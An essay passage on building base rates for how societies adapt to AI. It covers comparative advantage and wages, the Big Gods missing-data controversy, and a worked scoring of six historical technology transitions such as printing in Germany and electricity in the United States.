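A participant in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an old mailing-list exchange, suggested a reference class for events that seem to have no precedent. We could collect past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and count how many came true. Another objected that if no class is immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. The count would be useful because it would show how much to trust people who say this time is different. But it would group a forecast of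 human disempowerment with forecasts of flying cars and ignore the reasons for each.

Kahneman gave more practical advice in an interview quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). He suggested using several classes and comparing their statistics. If the statistics are similar, the forecast is probably about right, but if they differ, the forecaster needs to "do some more thinking". The statistics for the AI classes differ widely, so the next step is to ask which differences between the classes matter.

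Yudkowsky's test helps here if we apply it to one feature at a time. Farming took thousands of years to spread and the internet took a few decades, which puts AI's speed so far well within the class's range. But every technology in the class left economies dependent on people. If AI ends that dependence, it will differ from all of them in a way they don't differ from one another.

### Will people stay necessary?

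Optimists sometimes answer that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that it is best to specialise in what you do relatively well. Suppose an AI system can write 10 reports or answer 100 letters in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer 20 letters. The AI is ten times as fast at reports but only five times as fast at letters. If computing power is scarce, it makes sense to use AI for reports and leave the letters to people.

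That argument shows that people could find work, but not that it would pay well. The person answers 20 letters an hour, which AI could do in 12 minutes. If an hour of AI costs $5, those 12 minutes cost $1, so nobody has a reason to pay the person more than $1 an hour. That limit falls as AI gets cheaper. Machines limited what people would pay for a horse's work in the same way.

People would remain necessary in a stronger sense if AI left important work that only they could do. The past gives us some reason to expect new work. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60 percent of Americans in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But when those jobs appeared, nothing else could learn them as well as people could.

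People could also stay necessary because customers prefer them or the law requires them. Patients may want a human nurse, and a legislature can require that a human judge decide every criminal case. The future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which people control AI, could depend partly on rules like these. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken the rules. The outcome would depend on whether enough governments agreed on the same rules and enforced them while citizens still had the power to make them do so.

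Several observations could help to settle the disagreement before the transition is over.

| What to observe | If people remain necessary | If people are becoming unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Human time spent checking each piece of AI work | Levels off | Keeps falling towards zero |
| New kinds of work | People do most of it | AI does most of it from the start |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | Find other work at similar pay | Fall further behind, followed by older workers |
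| Spending that AI systems make without review | Stays a small part of the economy | Grows, and companies that require human approval lose business |
| Police and armed forces | Still need many people to carry out orders | Need few people who could refuse |

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Esposito and Zhang report August 2026 figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen 20 percent behind for the youngest workers and 7 percent behind for workers of all ages. But the number of people in AI-related jobs had grown 19 percent since November 2022, compared with 3 percent for all other jobs. Esposito and Zhang also cite studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in industries where AI helps most with starting one. In one of these studies, the new businesses were also smaller, so the increase may not add many jobs.

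Wages could be misleading for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which AI automates a growing share of tasks until none is left for people. Wages rise at first because AI makes the economy more productive and people are still essential for the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A decade of rising pay would fit this model and Narayanan and Kapoor's equally well, so the amount of human work in the newest jobs is probably a better early sign than wages.

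## What base rate does a fairer sample give?

To get a fairer base rate for adapting to a new technology, researchers would have to choose the cases, the unit, the outcome and the dates before looking at any results. Otherwise they could too easily settle on choices that give the answer they want. Nobody seems to have done this for technology transitions, but the steps are fairly clear.

### A procedure for sampling transitions

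1. State the claim. "Society will adapt to AI" is too vague to test. "Most people in a country that takes up AI will be better off 40 years later" can turn out true or false.
2. Fix the sampling frame, which is the full list that cases can come from. One option is to pair each technology in Lipsey and colleagues' catalogue of 24 with every society that left good enough records.
3. Apply an inclusion rule that ignores how things turned out, such as admitting every society in which most people came to depend on the technology. If that gives too many cases to study, pick some at random.
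4. Choose the unit, outcome variable and time window that fit the claim, and publish them before anyone looks up a result.
5. Have at least two people code each case separately from the same evidence.
6. Leave a cell blank if the evidence is missing, and report how many blanks there are.
7. Give less weight to cases that share a history.
8. Report the rate under every defensible set of choices.

Coders need to work separately because comparing their answers shows how far a verdict depends on who gives it. The share of cells on which they agree can be misleading, since two people who both say "success" most of the time will often agree by chance. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction:

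κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cells on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each call 18 of 24 cells successes, and they agree on 20 cells. That is 83 percent agreement, but chance alone would give 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent. So κ is about 0.56, which means they achieved only a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

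### How unknown gods became absent gods

The treatment of blank cells decided the result of a prominent study of world history. Some researchers think that belief in moralising gods, who punish wrongdoing, helped people cooperate in large societies. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested this idea in *Nature*, using Seshat, a databank on past societies. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, they used records from 414 societies in 30 regions. They concluded that moralising gods appeared only once a society had about a million people, which would be too late to explain its growth.

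In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found that 490 of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, or 61 percent, were marked as unknown or suspected unknown in Seshat. Whitehouse's team had counted all of these as evidence that people did not believe in moralising gods, without saying so in their paper. Of the 12 regions Whitehouse's team used to compare growth before and after belief in such gods appeared, only one, in China, had any evidence that the belief was absent beforehand.

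Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies, many of which had no writing. In Hawaii, for example, moralising gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although studies of Polynesian religion suggest that Hawaiians already believed in such gods.

Counting missing records as non-belief can create a false pattern. Suppose we have records for only two of ten small societies, and both believed in moralising gods. The rate among known cases is 100 percent, but it falls to 20 percent if we count the other eight as non-believers. Large societies with full records would then appear far more religious than small ones, even if there was no difference.

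When Beheim and colleagues removed the unknown values, moralising gods became likely in much smaller societies. They also found that moving the gods' first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data, reversed the result, so that the gods came before the main growth in social complexity. When they left out six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods, reversing the result took a shift of three centuries.

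Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, they published a corrected and extended analysis and said that the main findings had not changed significantly. The critique therefore undermined the original evidence without settling which came first. (Six of the critics worked on another database of religious history, which they declared as a competing interest.)

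A base rate for adaptation could go wrong in the same way. If a society left no records of famine or revolt, a careless researcher might write "no disaster" and count the case as a success. A pessimist might count a failure wherever nobody can prove that people gained. Leaving the outcome blank in such cases avoids both mistakes, though the cases with good records may still differ from the rest.

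### Auditing a list of historical events

Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* is a useful test for the procedure because it includes a table of precedents. The table lists the seven events that he says came closest to a singularity, meaning a break so sharp that familiar laws and institutions stop working. He argues that no past transition was a true singularity and that disruptive changes "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions".

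| Event | Outcome he describes | Whose outcome | End of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, about 3200 BC | Spread slowly over centuries | Not stated | Not stated |
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | Reordered society but did not permanently change government | Systems of government | Not stated |
| Printing, 1450s | Governance took decades | Not stated | Not stated |
| Columbian Exchange, after 1492 | States and markets absorbed huge demographic shifts | States and markets | Not stated |
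| Industrial Revolution, 18th–19th centuries | Came in waves, within political and resource limits | Economies | Not stated |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | Life went on under deterrence and treaties | The typical person | Still open |
| The internet, 1990s–2000s | Economics, law and human attention limited it | Media, commerce and politics | Still open |

Makrehchi gives no rule for deciding how close an event came to a singularity, so another researcher could not reproduce the list. Two of its seven events, the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic), are not technologies, and the list omits farming and electricity.

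The unit of analysis also changes from row to row, which matters most for the Columbian Exchange. European states and markets absorbed the changes, but the Spanish destroyed the Aztec and Inca states, so the disruption would hardly have seemed governable to an observer in the Aztec capital in 1521.

"Governable" has no fixed meaning in the table either. The Black Death seems to qualify because governments stayed much the same, while nuclear weapons qualify because governments created something new. If both stability and change count as success, it is hard to see what would count as failure. The word "eventually" makes failure even harder to identify, since any uncontrolled disruption can be counted as not governed yet.

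A different test is whether the states that faced each event at the start kept control through it. By that test, the Columbian Exchange is a failure, and nuclear weapons and the internet can't be scored yet because their histories are unfinished. Even if the other four all count as successes, the record drops from seven out of seven to four out of five.

Makrehchi doesn't calculate a success rate, and he warns that good outcomes are not automatic and that AI could bring catastrophic risks. He also proposes a better test for AI, which is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. The outcomes in that test are specific, and it has at least a rough time limit. He could apply it to the seven events too, although he says printing took decades to govern.

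### Six transitions under four rules

A small demonstration can show how much the rules matter. It uses six transitions: farming, the three-masted ship, printing, British textile machinery with steam, electricity, and computers. Each has one adopting region or country, and a start date by which people there were using the technology in many places. There are four rules for success:

- **Survival:** the human species still exists a century later.
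- **Wealth:** the adopting nation produces more per person after a century.
- **Working life:** most people in the adopting nation are better off after 40 years.
- **No victims:** within a century, use of the technology has not led to the enslavement of at least 100,000 people anywhere, or to the loss of at least half the members of a group that large.

The wealth and working-life rules count whatever happened, whether or not the technology caused it. The no-victims rule counts only harms with some link to the technology, because it covers the whole world and would otherwise include every atrocity of the century. Requiring that link makes it more lenient than the others.

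### Printing in Germany

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable type in Mainz in about 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 40 German cities, so the century to judge is 1500 to 1600.

It was a bad century for German living standards. Pfister (2022), in *Economic Growth in Germany, 1500–1850*, reconstructed output from wages, prices and employment. He estimates that output per person began falling after the 1510s and was 15 to 20 percent lower by some point between the 1590s and the 1620s. Food consumption per person fell by about 30 percent between the 1510s and the early 1570s, and real wages fell as well. Printing fails both the wealth rule and the working-life rule. (Under other assumptions about how people changed their diets, the early part of the decline is smaller.)

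The decline was probably caused by population growth rather than printing, as more people had to live off much the same land. Pfister, Riedel and Uebele found in *Real Wages and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth in Germany* that, until the middle of the seventeenth century, wages fell when population rose. Wages then recovered dramatically during the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which the paper attributes entirely to the loss of population. If we extended the window to about 1660, Germans would be roughly as well off as in 1500, but only because the war and the epidemics that came with it had reduced the population by about 40 percent.

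City growth gives better evidence of what printing itself did. Economists had found no sign of printing's effect in national productivity figures, so Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities. European cities that had a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more over the next century than cities that did not. The cities with presses had grown no faster than similar cities in the century before. Dittmar suggests that printed textbooks taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping, and that print shops brought scholars and craftsmen together. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, so these benefits stayed mostly local.

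Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to check whether printers had simply chosen cities that were about to grow. Casting good metal type required a secret alloy, and most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle in Mainz. Cities nearby therefore tended to get presses sooner, but they had not been growing faster and were no more likely to have a university. Using only the differences in adoption that distance explains, Dittmar estimated that a press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to far more than 78. He found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead.

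Ports with presses did extremely well, while other cities with presses had a small advantage that could have been due to chance. By 1800 the unadjusted gap between cities with and without early presses had shrunk to 7 points, although the gap was still large after Dittmar adjusted for differences such as city size. In Germany the unadjusted gap was only 4 points even in the first century.

City growth is also weak evidence of how most Germans fared. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so cities grew by attracting migrants. That suggests cities offered something better than the countryside, but only about one German in ten lived in a town of more than 5,000 people, so printing could have helped cities while the country as a whole became poorer.

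The no-victims rule is harder to apply to printing. Protestant reformers relied on printed pamphlets, and Dittmar says the religious wars that followed can't be treated as unrelated accidents. Printers also published manuals for witch-hunters, and European courts executed about 45,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750. But the millions who died in the French wars of religion came from several groups, none of which lost half its members, and the witch trials killed fewer than 100,000. Printing therefore passes the rule as written, but that result depends as much on where the threshold is set as on the harm printing did.

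### Electricity in the United States

Americans produced about seven times as much per person in 2000 as in 1900, so electricity passes the wealth rule. It also passes the working-life rule. Between 1900 and 1940, output per person rose by more than half and life expectancy rose from about 47 to 63, even though the country had not fully recovered from the Great Depression.

Sanitation, medicine and many other things also improved in those years, so studies that compare places with and without electricity give a better idea of what electricity itself contributed. David argued that the gains in productivity took decades to arrive, but Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, found that they came quickly in American manufacturing and lasted. Output and employment both grew where firms had been small, while productivity rose without creating more jobs where firms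 were already large.

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) uses records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers that electrified increased their productivity and output compared with those that did not, but the effects on workers were mixed. This is a reason not to credit electricity with everything Americans gained by 1940.

Electricity also had social effects that none of the four rules would detect. In *The Social Consequences of Technological Change*, Benetti (2026) used census records and old maps of high-voltage lines to compare American counties as the grid reached them between 1900 and 1940. Benetti found that electrification reduced residential segregation among manufacturing workers and led to more marriages between immigrants and people born in the United States. It did not change the names parents gave their children, another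 common measure of assimilation.

Dams are the main objection to electricity under the no-victims rule. The World Commission on Dams counted more than 45,000 large dams by 2000. It estimated that dams had physically displaced 40 to 80 million people, according to extracts in the World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams report*. Many of these dams were built for irrigation or flood control, so electricity was responsible for only part of the displacement. Losing a home to a reservoir is also different from being killed or enslaved. Electricity therefore passes, but it would fail if the rule included forced removal.

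### The other four transitions

Farming in Central Europe, from about 5300 BC, passes the survival rule and has no score under the other three. The dates are too imprecise for such short windows, nobody can measure output per person, and we can't infer from the early farmers' shorter height what happened to most people within 40 years. Ancient DNA shows that farmers with roots in Anatolia largely replaced the local foragers, but it can't show how many foragers there had been, or whether they were killed, died of disease or were outnumbered.

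The adopting nation for the three-masted ship is Spain, from 1500. The ship fails the no-victims rule because of the deaths of Indigenous Americans and the enslavement of Africans. The wealth cell is blank because Spain may have lost its gains by 1600, when the window ends. Pfister compares estimates for several countries and concludes that Atlantic trade benefited Spain until the 1560s. The working-life cell is also blank, because most Spaniards lived off the land and there is little evidence that ocean trade had improved their lives by 1540.

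British textile machinery and steam, from 1780, easily pass the wealth rule but fail the no-victims rule because slavery expanded in the American South. The working-life cell is blank because, at Gallardo Albarrán's growth rates, average welfare was only about 8 percent higher in 1820 than in 1780, and an average gain that small could easily have missed most people. If the window had started in 1760, Britain would probably have failed the working-life rule.

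For computers in the United States, the survival, wealth and no-victims cells cover the century from 1980, so they can't be filled in until 2080. The working-life rule covers 40 years, which ended in 2020. The Census Bureau reports that the typical American household's income rose by more than a quarter over that period after inflation, so computers pass that rule.

### The results

| Transition | Survival | Wealth | Working life | No victims |
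|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, Central Europe, 5300 BC | Success | | | |
| Three-masted ship, Spain, 1500 | Success | | | Failure |
| Printing, Germany, 1500 | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Textile machinery and steam, Britain, 1780 | Success | Success | | Failure |
| Electricity, United States, 1900 | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Computers, United States, 1980 | | | Success | |
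| Success rate among known cells | 5 of 5 (100 percent) | 2 of 3 (67 percent) | 2 of 3 (67 percent) | 2 of 4 (50 percent) |
| Rate if every blank is a failure | 83 percent | 33 percent | 33 percent | 33 percent |
| Rate if every blank is a success | 100 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent | 67 percent |

The table only shows how much a base rate depends on the rules. Its percentages don't estimate the chance that people will adapt to AI, because the six transitions are not a random sample, anyone coding them already knows roughly how they turned out, and a single change can move a rate by 25 percentage points or more.

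Nine of the 24 cells are blank. The wealth rate can be anywhere from 33 to 83 percent depending on how the blanks are treated, a wider range than the differences between the wealth, working-life and no-victims rules. Farming provides evidence only about survival.

The rate drops to one in four under a stricter standard, which counts a transition as a success only if it passes all four rules. Electricity passes, while the ship, printing and the British machinery each fail at least one. Farming and computers are undecided, so the rate excludes them.

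The cases are also not fully independent. Two of the three known cells for working life, electricity and computers, come from the United States in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, and computers depend on electricity. If these two count as one case, the success rate under that rule drops from 67 to 50 percent.

### Cells that historians would dispute

Printing's failure under the wealth rule is the most debatable result. An economist could argue that the test should be whether printing made Germany richer than it would otherwise have been. Dittmar's study suggests that it may have helped. If so, printing should count as a success, and the wealth rate becomes three out of three. But the economist would then have to apply the same test to the British and American successes.

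The choice of nation is just as open to dispute. Pfister says that Atlantic trade benefited the northern Netherlands as well as Spain, and the Dutch kept their gains for longer. If the Netherlands were the adopting nation for the ship, the result would probably change from a blank to a success. The working-life rule has a similar problem, because it counts only people in the adopting nation. The Americas had far more people than Spain in 1500, and very few of them can have gained from Spanish ships by 1540, so the ship fails if they are counted.

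Some economists would also question whether computers count as a success. A typical household's income can rise because more of its members work, and the wages of many American men without a degree hardly grew over those 40 years. A coder who judged by individual wages might leave the cell blank or record computers as a failure for some groups.

The no-victims rule produces the widest disagreement. A historian who counts people forced out by dams and everyone who died in religious wars would mark both electricity and printing as failures, leaving no successes in four known cases. Another might blame American slavery on planters and politicians instead of textile machinery, which would raise the rate to three in four and leave the ship as the only failure, because of the epidemics.
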